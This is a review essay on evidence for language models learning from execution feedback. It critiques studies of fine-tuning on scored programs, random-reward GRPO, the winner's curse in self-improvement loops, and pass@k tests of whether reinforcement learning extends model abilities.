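The evidence for the design of whole networks looks better at first. Adhikari and colleagues studied language models that edit existing networks, and trained the top 20 networks from each of three models for 50 epochs. Among the networks that finished, the rank correlation between one-epoch and 50-epoch scores was 0.926 for Mistral-7B's networks, 0.635 for Qwen's and 0.495 for DeepSeek-Coder's.

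But Mistral's top 20 consisted of nine networks for handwritten digits, ten for facial attributes and one for SVHN. A correlation across such a mixture partly reflects which dataset is easier. Suppose eight digit networks all score higher than eight face networks, both after one epoch and after 50, and the order within each group is random. The rank correlation would still be 0.75 on average. DeepSeek-Coder's top 20 were all digit networks, so its figure avoids this problem, but their final accuracies differed by only 0.7 points and just 12 runs were usable. None of the networks was for CIFAR-10, so this test does not show whether one-epoch scores are reliable on that dataset.

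### Does the quality of the score explain where fine-tuning helped?

Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model trained on pairs ordered by one-epoch accuracy can produce better long-run results only where that order also holds after longer training. This fits the results on SVHN, where the correlation was high and both models improved, and on CIFAR-100, where it was near zero and neither did.

CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this pattern well. The correlation there was also near zero, yet fine-tuned Qwen improved by 7.4 points, more than three times as much as either model on SVHN. Part of this gain may come from a low starting point, since base Qwen's best function was almost 6 points behind base OlympicCoder's, and base Qwen might have closed that gap with another ten attempts. Luck in the first ten functions could also explain some of the results that do fit the pattern.

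An uninformative score should make fine-tuning useless, but it doesn't obviously explain why the CIFAR-100 results got 6 to 9 points worse. Imitation might explain the drop. Fine-tuning trained the models on a large collection of automatically generated functions, the best of which reached 50.3% after 20 epochs. The fine-tuned models reached 48.7% and 49.1%, much closer to this figure than to the base models' 54.4% and 58.3%. Fine-tuning may have replaced good practices learned in pretraining with the collection's conventions, such as its fixed image size of 64 pixels.

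A more basic difficulty is that the comparison mixes learning with selection. Each base model wrote only ten functions, so no selection took place. The fine-tuned models' ten functions were the top 4% of 270 by one-epoch score. Where this score predicts the 20-epoch result well, selection should improve that result even if the model learned nothing from fine-tuning. Where it predicts poorly, selection cannot help, and it does harm if the score favors functions that barely change the images. Selection alone would therefore also produce larger gains where the score is a better predictor. To separate learning from selection, the researchers could train for 20 epochs with ten functions drawn at random from each fine-tuned model.

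All the results also come from a single run. For network training alone, this is a minor problem. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Noise of this size could obscure OlympicCoder's 1-point loss on CIFAR-10 but not a 9-point loss. But fine-tuning the language models and sampling the functions are also random. Each of the six comparisons uses one fine-tuning run and one draw of ten functions from the base model, and nobody has measured how much either varies.

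### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A search can overrate the program it picks even when scores are correct on average. If a trainer measures many programs and keeps the one with the highest score, that program is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so its score will tend to fall when the trainer measures it again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even when no program exploits a flaw in the test.

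Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of the effect. Suppose that the true accuracies of the candidates have standard deviation *s*, and that each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation *e*. If both follow a bell curve, then on average

true advantage of the winner = [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × measured advantage,

where the advantage is the distance from the average candidate. If *s* and *e* are both 2 points, the fraction is one half. The best of ten candidates then appears to be 4.4 points above average but is really 2.2 points above. The best of 6,000 appears to be 10.5 points above and is really 5.2.

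Hu and Tang also measured the problem in practice, in loops where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. The models' weights did not change. When the loop used the same 16 test questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment, a model started with good instructions and the loop used 16 questions. On one task, the score on those questions rose by an average of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the other questions fell by 2.2 points. On a second task, the score rose by an average of 14.1 points, while accuracy on the other questions did not change.

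Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve the final results. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the exaggeration in reported results on average, though a single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points. In a loop that changes the weights, programs that scored well by luck would cause further harm because they become training examples.

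Shrestha and colleagues use the same idea to explain the poor results of their brute-force search, which tried 6,000 automatically generated functions per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the functions it selected had the highest average one-epoch score of any source and the lowest average accuracy after 20 epochs. The researchers argue that a search over thousands of noisy scores picks the functions whose scores most overstate their quality, and that language models avoid this problem because they propose so few. They recommend taking the best of a few generated candidates over the best of thousands.

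Noise alone does not support this advice. In the example above, the best of 6,000 is more overrated than the best of ten, but it is also better. For a larger search to end up worse, either the score must systematically favor the wrong functions or the larger collection must be worse to begin with. The score may favor the wrong functions because training for one epoch penalizes augmentation. The larger collection may be worse because the brute-force functions could use only a fixed list of operations at 64 pixels, whereas the language models could choose any size. Given what Richter and colleagues found, the choice of size could account for much of the language models' 7.6-point lead on CIFAR-10. Shrestha and colleagues note that they did not retrain a random sample of the brute-force functions, which would have been a useful control.

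### A theory of the loop

If the score is a good guide, does repeated fine-tuning have to improve the model? Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, try to prove that it does. They treat the loop as a cross-entropy method, in which fine-tuning fits the model to the programs above the accuracy threshold. Fitting means choosing the weights θ that minimize the KL divergence from the distribution of kept programs, *k*, to the model:

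KL(*k* ‖ *p*θ) = Σ *k*(*y*) log *k*(*y*) − Σ *k*(*y*) log *p*θ(*y*).

The first sum does not depend on the weights, and the second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Minimizing that loss therefore minimizes the whole expression, so fine-tuning on the kept programs is a step of the cross-entropy method.

From this, Adhikari and colleagues derive that the average quality of the model's programs never falls from one cycle to the next, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. The proof depends on several assumptions:

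- The model must sometimes write a program above the threshold before training begins.
- With enough samples, the training set must come to resemble the good programs that the current model writes. This is doubtful when old seed examples make up most of the set, as they did in the study by Khalid and colleagues.
- If the model imitates a set of programs that are on average at least as good as its own, its average quality must not fall. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theory paper describes the condition as currently unverifiable for models that train with LoRA.

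The proof that the model eventually writes only programs above the threshold also assumes that the model is flexible enough, within the restricted set of weights, to give every such program a positive probability. Adhikari and colleagues say that LoRA generally violates this assumption.

The paper compares the theory with data from its network-editing experiment, in which smoothed average accuracy rose from about 62% to 68%. But those models never trained on their own successes, which is the step the theorem describes, so the rise does not confirm the theorem.

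The theory also defines quality as first-epoch accuracy. Even if every assumption holds, the proof shows only that the loop gets better at producing high first-epoch scores. A separate result covers the link to full training. It assumes that the one-epoch score equals the final accuracy plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. If SNR is the variance of the final accuracies divided by the variance of the noise, then

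linear correlation = 1 / √(1 + 1/SNR),

rank correlation = (6/π) · arcsin(linear correlation / 2).

The linear correlation measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. For example, an SNR of 1/3 gives a linear correlation of 0.5. To convert this to a rank correlation, we take the arcsine of half of it, which is 0.253, and multiply by 6/π to get 0.48. This conversion is a standard result for bell-shaped data, so the theory depends mainly on the assumption about noise.

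This assumption failed in the test. Mistral's networks had an SNR of 0.33, which implies a rank correlation of 0.48, but the measured correlation was 0.926. For Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder, the formula gives 0.10, but the measured correlations were 0.635 and 0.495. Adhikari and colleagues emphasize that the model with the highest SNR also had the highest correlation, which is true but much weaker support for the assumption.

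One reason for the mismatch is that weaker networks have more room to improve. If one network rises from 73% to 93% and another from 97% to 99%, their ranking stays the same, but the formula counts the 18-point difference between their gains as noise. The formula can also err in the opposite direction, because it does not allow for a negative correlation, which can occur if one epoch consistently favors the wrong functions.

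*Signal and Noise* (2025) gives better support for the general idea that a clear signal makes small experiments more reliable. It used the ranking of small language models on various benchmarks to predict the ranking of larger ones. The signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how often these predictions were right, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. This supports checking a score before using it for training, but it does not validate the formula.

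### Which reading survives

The evidence still supports the weakest reading of "internalize", that training shifts a model's output toward programs with high scores. It is less conclusive for image transformations than for network design because the trend in the first study is uneven and the numbers of functions in the second are unequal.

The stronger reading requires the advantage to last under conditions the model was never scored on, and the evidence for that is mixed. Both models' functions did better on SVHN after 20 epochs. Fine-tuned Qwen's best CIFAR-10 result also carried over to another network. One of its functions was the best with MobileNetV2, at 87.6%, although Qwen's training had used only scores from ResNet-18. But on CIFAR-100, the models learned to score higher after one epoch and did worse after 20. The stronger reading is therefore not true of such training in general,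 and the unequal selection leaves it unproven even on SVHN. Twenty epochs is also short for testing augmentation, whose benefits often appear only in much longer training.

A model that had learned what works in the strongest sense could also predict how well somebody else's function would do. Neither study tested this. The fine-tuning prompts included measured accuracies, but the model always had to answer with code.

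## How much of the gain comes from the feedback, and how much from what the model already knew?

A model can improve during training on execution feedback without learning from the feedback. The training may only make it follow the answer format more reliably or use a skill from pretraining more often, and rewards unrelated to the quality of its programs might have the same effect. Comparing the model before and after training can't separate these causes. To separate them, an experimenter has to remove or falsify the information in the feedback, or measure how good the model's output was before any feedback arrived.

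| Control | What the experimenter does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Rewards outputs by coin flip | Gains that come from the training procedure itself |
| Shuffled scores | Assigns real scores to the wrong programs | The same, with as many high and low scores as before |
| Withheld scores | Shows the model its earlier attempts without their results | What the model achieves from prior knowledge alone |
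| Misleading description | Describes a different task in the prompt | How far the prior depends on the description |
| First-proposal test | Scores the model's first output, before any feedback | How good the prior is at the start |

For filtered fine-tuning, shuffling the scores is usually a better control than flipping coins, because it keeps the amount of training data the same. If 2% of a model's programs pass, a filter based on fair coin flips keeps 25 times as many programs as the real one. What the control tests depends on which scores are shuffled. Shuffling accuracies among the networks that trained successfully tests whether the accuracies mattered, while shuffling results among all programs, including those that crashed, tests whether execution feedback mattered at all.

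### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained language models on mathematics with GRPO, using rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with random rewards and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. These figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards. Almost three quarters of the gain on this benchmark therefore required no information about which answers were right.

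Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

The effect of coin-flip rewards is puzzling because the increases and decreases they cause in each answer's probability should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With a typical setting, the rule stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%, and stops lowering it once it has shrunk by 20%. The rule can limit changes in both directions for a token with a probability of 0.02, but only decreases for a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. Random rewards could therefore gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of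 computer code, which apparently helped on these problems.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, which they also found in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model instead. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so a reward given by coin flip rarely goes to one. They also note that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format. The size of a gain therefore depends partly on how well the chosen prompt worked before training.

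Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

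More than one of these explanations may be right, and the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the dispute is still open. Whichever are right, a gain on a benchmark older than the model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### The same test at 37 points in a model's training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, reduced the contamination problem by generating their own arithmetic word problems. To vary how much the model already knew, they used published checkpoints, or saved copies, of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from different points in its training. They took 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, including grade-school mathematics. They gave each checkpoint 500 GRPO updates, with four answers per update. Four runs rewarded correct answers,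 and eight assigned rewards by a fair coin flip. They then measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

They repeated the experiment at 12 of the checkpoints with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Here the true reward was execution feedback, which was 1 if the program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows average accuracy across runs for some of the checkpoints.

| Task | Point in training | Before | After true rewards | After random rewards |
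|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% |
| Arithmetic | 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% |
| Python | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 7.0% | 21.3% | 4.8% |
| Python | 13 billion tokens into mid-training | 0% | 20.6% | 2.4% |
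| Python | 26 billion tokens into mid-training | 0% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| Python | 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 0% | 23.4% | 2.4% |

True rewards did much better than random ones. In arithmetic, they led by more than 14 points at 34 of the 37 checkpoints. The other three were the earliest, when neither reward had much effect. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, but with only four pairs of runs, Mao and colleagues' test can't produce a p-value below 0.125, however large the difference. The consistency across checkpoints is better evidence. Averaged over the 12 mid-training checkpoints, true rewards raised accuracy by 76 points and random rewards by less than 4. The comparison is slightly unequal because the random runs also had a small extra term in their objective.

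The Python results are the most relevant to execution feedback. During mid-training, all 16 runs with true rewards ended between 16.5% and 27.0%, while only 3 of the 32 runs with random rewards ended above 10%. Because MBPP is an old benchmark, the model may have memorized some of the solutions, but training with random rewards rarely led the model to produce them.

The test results did not necessarily supply the ability to solve the problems. At three of the four mid-training checkpoints, the model started with a score of 0%, counting only its most likely program for each problem. True rewards could have an effect only because some of the programs it sampled during training passed.

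The gain therefore depends on feedback and prior knowledge in combination, more like a product than a sum. The same rule for rewarding correct arithmetic answers produced a gain of 0.4 points early in pretraining and 79.5 points at the end. Replacing those rewards with coin flips cut the gain at the end of pretraining to 4.3 points. Mao and colleagues call a checkpoint "dormant" when neither rewards for correct answers nor random rewards help, "receptive" when only rewards for correct answers do, and "autodidactic" when random rewards help too. Two other models, SmolLM2 and OLMo-3, also improved with rewards for correct answers before they improved with random ones, if random ones helped at all.

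### What the random runs learned

Random rewards sometimes worked well. Five billion tokens into mid-training, four of the eight arithmetic runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across the mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8. Of the 35 mid-training runs that reached 50% at some evaluation, only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. This is roughly what we would expect if random rewards push the weights in random directions, some of which happen to improve the answers.

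Reporting only the best run would give a very different impression. Choosing that run also requires knowing the right answers, which restores some of the information the coin flip removed. Choosing one of eight runs adds at most 3 bits, but Mao and colleagues point out that even 1 bit can be enough to pick an excellent model over a poor one.

Part of the gain from true rewards had little to do with arithmetic. At the end of pretraining, the model often answered the question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take the answer from the made-up question. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the new question, the starting accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%. If the trained models would still score about 82% under this rule, about 40 points of the 80-point gain came from better answers and the rest from learning when to stop.

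The successful random runs had a different problem with format. They usually had the right number but had not learned to put it on a separate, marked line, as the prompt had asked. When the scorer required this, all 15 runs that had ended at 50% or more fell below 50%, and 11 of them fell to zero.

To find out why the later checkpoints responded more, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both checkpoints received the same rewards for the same wrong answers. But the evidence is weak. Only one of six planned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing,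 and it concerned the size of the changes, whether scores rose or fell.

The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the practice questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, 16 of 32 runs still changed by more than 10 points, with 4 gains and 12 losses. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run changed that much. The instruction apparently led the model to write something like a solution, and the coin flips then made parts of that behavior more or less likely.

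Random rewards can make a model worse, so subtracting their result from that of true rewards can overstate how much the model learned from the feedback. In Chaudhry's experiment, training with true rewards raised the base model's score by 10.5 points, and training with coin-flip rewards lowered it by 19.6. The difference is 30.1 points, almost three times the improvement from true rewards. Mao and colleagues saw this damage directly in a small experiment that used true rewards for 50 updates and random rewards for the next 450. One run had reached 90.5% by the hundredth update and ended at 3.0%. Filtered fine-tuning on randomly chosen programs is probably a less damaging control, because it only trains the model to imitate what it already writes.

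### Separating prior and feedback in the prompt

Some experiments test learning within the prompt by putting earlier results there without changing the model's weights. They provide no evidence about learning in the weights, but they make it easier to separate the prior from the feedback, because the experimenter can edit either one and prompt the model again.

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro tune the adaptation of neural operators, networks that learn to predict the solutions of differential equations, to new conditions, such as a faster flow or a different equation. In each of 20 trials, the language model chose twelve settings, including the learning rate and the loss function, and then received the adapted operator's error. Its final error was lower than that of random search in all 36 comparisons, and lower than that of the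 Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard optimization method, in 35.

The model had much of this advantage before it received any score. Its median first proposal beat 91.7% of the random configurations for the same problem. The best of eleven random configurations would rank about that high on average, so the model's prior knowledge was worth about that many random trials, or roughly half of the 20.

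However, random configurations are easy to beat. Their learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and common default settings might also have beaten most of them. Chan and Mora Jimenez did not include default settings in their comparison.

They then tested whether the first proposal depended on the description of the problem. The prompt described either advection, in which a flow carries a pattern along at constant speed, or Burgers' equation, whose solutions can form steep fronts. The description did not always match the equation the operator had to learn. The median proposed learning rate was 0.001 with the advection text and 0.0005 with the Burgers' text, whichever equation was the real one.

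But the effect was detectable in only one of the twelve settings. The model chose the higher learning rate in 40% of proposals when it had no description of the equation, 39% with the Burgers' text, and 80% with the advection text. Most of the prior therefore seems to be general knowledge about fine-tuning networks, and only a little of it is specific to the equation.

To test the effect of the feedback, Chan and Mora Jimenez went back to points in the middle of a search, reassigned the scores among the configurations tried so far, and asked the model for its next proposal again. They measured the distance between two proposals as the average difference across the twelve settings, with numerical settings scaled from 0 to 1 and each change of category, such as a different loss function, counted as 1.

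Reassigning the scores moved the next proposal by an extra 0.085, about as much as one change of category (1/12, or 0.083). The effect was positive in all 18 searches tested. As a control, rewriting the scores in scientific notation (for example, 0.0129 as 1.29e-2) changed more characters in the prompt than the reassignment did, but moved the proposals no further than asking the same question twice.

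The model's next proposal therefore depended on which configuration had received which score, but this doesn't show that the model responded sensibly. Chan and Mora Jimenez regenerated only the next proposal and never ran a complete search with false scores, so it is unknown how much of the final advantage came from the feedback.

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) compared final results instead. Over six rounds of new measurements in each of 36 datasets, a frozen language model adjusted the settings of a small program that predicts the effects of protein mutations. When the measurements were random, its adjustments raised a transformed rank correlation by 0.043 over leaving the settings unchanged.

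In another version, the model also controlled which mutations to measure. Feedback in every round did not detectably beat a single recommendation in the first round. The difference was −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to +0.007), so any benefit from repeated feedback is probably small. Zeng and Luo did not run the single-recommendation control with randomly chosen measurements, the setting where the adjustments had improved ranking most.

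The evidence on whether language models use results when choosing laboratory experiments is mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that several language-model agents were largely insensitive to their results, while Wainrib and colleagues found that sufficiently capable models benefited. Both groups used randomized results as a control, which can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) withheld the results instead. Its models selected 100 genes in each of ten rounds, trying to find those that affected a cell's behavior. Every language model tested did slightly worse without the results. With them, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many relevant genes as random selection would, compared with 4.38 times as many without them. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Since random selection would score 1, the results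 account for about a tenth of these two models' advantage over it.

### What a study needs before it can credit the feedback

To credit the feedback for a change in the weights, a study needs at least one more training run with false scores and everything else the same. The study by Khalid and colleagues lacks this control. One such run is not enough because results can vary widely. Mao and colleagues' eight random runs from a single checkpoint ended between 2.5% and 77.5%. A study should therefore compare the average of several runs with true scores to the average of several with false scores, and report the base model's accuracy. If the models trained on false scores end above the base model, that much of the gain from true scores does not come from the information in them. The difference between the two averages exaggerates what the true scores taught if training on false scores made the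 model worse.

The test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated. The researchers should also read some of the base model's failed answers to check that it was unable to solve the problems and that the scorer had not just misread the format of its answers.

When a model searches using earlier results in its prompt, researchers should compare its first proposal with sensible default settings as well as random ones. They should then repeat the whole search twice, once with the results withheld and once with them shuffled. The difference in final performance between the runs with true and withheld results measures how much the feedback contributed, and the shuffled run shows how much harm false feedback can do.

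## Can execution rewards teach a model programs it could not write before?

Even when execution feedback clearly caused a gain, training may only have made the model more likely to write programs that the base model already wrote occasionally. Researchers call this sharpening. They use the term extension when the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in practice.

Language models can reach new results. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It is still unclear whether such results come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, or the large number of attempts.

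### Pass@k

The usual way to tell sharpening from extension is to compare models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs solves a task. If each sample succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 2% of a model's samples solve a problem, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 256 samples will solve it. Training that raises the share to 60% increases pass@1 thirtyfold but hardly changes pass@256. A large gain in pass@1 therefore need not mean that the model has gained a new ability.

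In practice *p* is unknown. Researchers sample *n* programs for a task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs drawn from the *n* samples all fail. This estimator is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that inserting *c*/*n* for *p* in the first formula gives values that are consistently too low. With one pass among four samples, for example, the estimator gives a pass@2 of 50%, and the simpler formula gives 44%.

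A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 tasks in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves each of 90 tasks in 40% of its attempts and never solves the other ten. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 36%, while pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 90%.

A score of zero does not prove that a model can't solve a task. If all 128 samples fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or 0.3% if all 1,024 samples fail (the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals).

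### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem (small *k*), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed many. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

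| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the problems it was trained on, the model solved slightly fewer within 256 attempts after training than before. With five other reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, roughly where the base model started.

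Code is a stricter test than mathematics because a model can guess a number but is unlikely to pass every unit test by guessing. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Coder-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M that other researchers had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. In their list of results for about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20. They had 19 of these in common, so training gained one problem and lost four. That difference could easily be chance, so the list is weak evidence that training reduced the range of problems the model could solve. It is better evidence that training did not extend that range, since only one of the 20 problems the trained model solved was new.

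*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached through wrong reasoning. It finds that reward-trained models do better than base models at every *k* when the reasoning must also be correct. This objection to pass@k matters much less for code than for mathematics.

The range seems to narrow in some cases but not others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a Qwen3-14B model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may be a single problem. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on grade-school arithmetic did not fall during training. It is better supported that pass@k at large *k* often fails to grow.

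The range of problems a model can solve can grow when its training data contain solutions from another source. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k* (number of attempts per problem) they tested, which training on scores had not achieved.

These benchmarks all cover ordinary mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that the negative results hold only for tasks like these, where the base model already has a high pass@k and so has little room to improve.

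### Programs in an invented language

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu, Diao and colleagues, was an early counterexample. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the training extended a model's abilities on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model had done poorly. Sun and colleagues note that such evidence often comes from training on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

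Sun and colleagues therefore built DELTA, a benchmark of narrow families of programming problems. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no solution could be in any model's pretraining data. A program consists mainly of nodes that remove a color from the front of the tape and route the robot, and nodes that add a color to the end. In the family they studied most closely, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

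Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training it using GRPO with a pass/fail reward did not help, because all the programs in a group failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with almost no program passing every test. They continued training from that point with the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed. Then the pass rate suddenly climbed to almost 100%, and the final model solved the whole test set.

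This is hard to describe as sharpening in the ordinary sense, because the base model's average success rate was probably below 0.03% if the test used all 12,800 samples. But the rate may not have been zero, and the method may not have been new to the model. Finding a pattern in a sequence is a standard programming exercise with many published solutions in other languages. The model may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language, and the result would still be a program it could not write before.

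Sun and colleagues also tested whether what a model learns carries over to other tasks. They trained the same model on six kinds of bouncing-ball simulation, such as one with a moving container and one with gravity. It then wrote correct programs for 60–70% of problems that combined two of these features, although it had not been trained on these combinations and had solved almost none of them before training. It solved fewer than 10% of the hardest single-feature problems, and still almost none of the problems that required a different kind of idea, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat.

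Combining skills was harder in mathematics than in code. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, found strong gains on individual skills but only limited gains on problems that required two together. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier because a program can combine two features by merging two modules, without a new reasoning step.

### Experiments with known pretraining data

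Outsiders cannot check what the pretraining data of a model such as Qwen contained, so several groups have trained small models from scratch on artificial data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems of two to ten operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems of up to ten operations, GRPO improved pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever lengths it was applied to. Applying it to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. The gains reached 42 points. Training on much harder problems did not work as well.

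According to Zhang and colleagues, training can extend what a model is able to write only if pretraining has not already covered the tasks and the model can only just solve the practice problems. This reconciles much of the evidence, since Yue and colleagues tested models on problems where pass@k was already high, while Sun and colleagues tested theirs on problems where it was zero.

In a second experiment, a small amount of pretraining data from a new setting was enough for reinforcement learning to transfer a skill to it. Zhang and colleagues retold the same arithmetic in a different setting, for example with schools instead of zoos. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill to it. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

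In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied what a model learns when it has to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules such as *ae* → *c* and *bc* → *a*. They pretrained the model on single steps, so it could turn *bae* into *bc* and then into *a*. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the limit of 256 tokens. For the two hardest groups, the base model found no solution to any of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

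The model did so by combining steps into shortcuts. For example, it wrote *bae* → *a* directly instead of in two steps, which is valid but never appeared as a single step in pretraining. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. They appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions; the same number scattered among other moves was not enough.

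Filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. Both methods used fresh samples, so this comparison isolates the value of failed answers better than Chaudhry's did. The reward checked only the final letter and the format, so a successful answer could include a false step. Filtered fine-tuning imitates the whole answer, including that step. Under GRPO, suppose that *n* answers in a group of *G* succeed, and that a certain step occurs in *a* of the successes and *b* of the failures. The net push on the step is proportional to

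*a*/*n* − *b*/(*G* − *n*).

A false step that occurs in 50% of successful attempts and 80% of failed ones becomes less common, even though filtered fine-tuning would train the model to write it.

One limitation is that the token limit made the problems difficult. With more tokens, the base model might have solved them step by step. It learned a new, shorter procedure, which is not quite the same as learning to solve problems it could not have solved under any conditions.

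Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that the original model rarely solved in 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a simplification that no example had shown and no training problem had required. However, Qwen3-4B's pretraining had included ordinary logic, and disguising the names of the operations may not have fully hidden their similarity to it.

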